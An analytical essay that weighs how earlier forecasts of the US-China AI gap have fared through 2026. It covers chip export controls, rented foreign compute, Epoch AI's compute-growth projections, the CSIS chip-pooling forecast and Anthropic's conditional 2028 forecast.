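In October 2024, as Nvidia was preparing to replace the H100's generation of chips with the much faster Blackwell, Xu (2024) published *The US-China AI Gap Widens in 2026*. Xu also predicted, in the subtitle, that Blackwell would turn the "chip war" into a "cloud war".

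For most of 2026, the gap between American and Chinese AI seemed to be narrowing rather than widening. In April, *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported Stanford's finding that China had almost caught up. In August, Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) reported that the American lead was narrowing.

Xu's forecast did better in the autumn because American companies released several strong models. Gradient Flow's *China’s AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* describes the American lead in coding agents as large and not obviously shrinking, and explains that chip shortages slow Chinese laboratories' testing and improvement cycle. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. Still, a few months of wider gaps only weakly support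 a forecast about the whole year.

The forecast may have been early rather than wrong. New chips take about 12 to 18 months to affect new models, so those that reached data centres during 2025 should make a difference between early 2026 and mid-2027. Chinese companies also got around the restriction by renting chips. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. The "cloud war" in Xu's subtitle therefore described 2026 well, and in November the US government restricted this kind of rental too.

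### Why the forecasts missed

Forecasters often assumed that the rules would stay the same or keep moving in the same direction. After the October 2023 update, Rhodium Group's *All In* advised chip designers against making fast chips for China because "The rules will catch up." Nvidia made the H20 anyway. The US government blocked that chip in 2025 but soon relented. By January 2026 it was moving to allow sales of the far more powerful H200, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reported.

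Many forecasts also left out the delay between restricting chips and affecting models. Commentators declared the controls a failure only 15 months after the October 2023 update, when the first models affected by it were only just due. The later controls on high-bandwidth memory took about two years to have their full effect. A fair test of a chip rule may take two years, and the US government has rarely kept its rules unchanged for that long.

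Commentators also read too much into single events. R1 was one release from an unusually good team that had plenty of chips by Chinese standards. Lohn and Musser similarly read too much into the lack of a release when they treated the wait for GPT-4 as a sign that OpenAI had changed direction. Because the measured gap swings with each big release, a forecast based on the latest model tends to be wrong within months.

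### Forecasts that are still open

Epoch AI predicts that longer lead times will slow the growth of compute. It estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using the result, because the developer needs new data centres, then power plants, and eventually chip factories. Investors also prefer to see returns from one stage before they pay for the next.

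When Epoch AI made its forecast, OpenAI had about $15 billion of compute and its spending was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expects the delays to push that to around 2035. The forecast covers a company's total compute, so training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers used a larger share of their chips for training. Whitfill and colleagues also base their forecast of a delay on a slowdown in compute.

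Spending shows no sign of this slowdown yet. By November 2026 OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. The evidence from construction fits the forecast better. Gigawatt data centres take about two years to build, as Epoch AI assumed. The largest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. That would be growth of about 2.2-fold a year, slightly slower than the 2.5-fold annual growth of leading AI supercomputers up to 2025.

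Training runs may also stop getting longer. Their length has grown 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and developers should reach that limit around 2027. If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would then fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Developers could avoid this by using more chips at once.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* forecasts that the Chinese government could, in the near term, pool enough smuggled, weakened and domestic chips for at least one laboratory to match the largest American clusters. Those clusters then had about 100,000 chips, and the laboratory could possibly also match later ones of 300,000 to 500,000. The paper forecasts that this supply would "hit a wall" by around 2030, when a single model may need millions of chips.

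American clusters have since grown faster than the visible Chinese ones. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's data centre at Horinger implies about 105,000 H100 equivalents. That is roughly the size of the leading American cluster when CSIS was writing, and a fourteenth of the size of the largest one now. But CSIS expects China to hide its progress, perhaps for one or two years, which makes the first part of the forecast hard to disprove. CSIS's count of Chinese chips leaves out smuggled chips and foreign data centres, which together provide about half of the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate.

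Anthropic's *2028* (2026) states its conditions more clearly. If the United States stops chip smuggling, closes off foreign data centres, tightens controls on chipmaking tools and prevents unauthorised distillation, Anthropic thinks American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones in 2028. If the United States does not take these steps, or loosens its controls, Anthropic expects Chinese models to be only a few months behind. It argues that more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and that AI will increasingly do this research itself.

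Anthropic would benefit commercially from the policies it recommends, because they would hold back competitors and make its models harder to copy. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* calls the timing of Anthropic's paper "no coincidence", and the newsletter ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of ignoring contrary evidence. However, Anthropic's position on chip sales isn't purely self-serving. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, is a major investor in Anthropic, according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026).

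A bigger problem is that Anthropic calls the existing controls very successful while attributing China's strong models largely to loopholes. It could therefore take a wide gap as evidence that the controls work, or a narrow one as a reason to tighten them. The 2028 forecast is easier to test. The November rule on foreign data centres meets one of the forecast's conditions, at least on paper. If the government enforces all the measures and Chinese models are still less than a year behind in 2028, Anthropic will have overestimated how much the controls can achieve.
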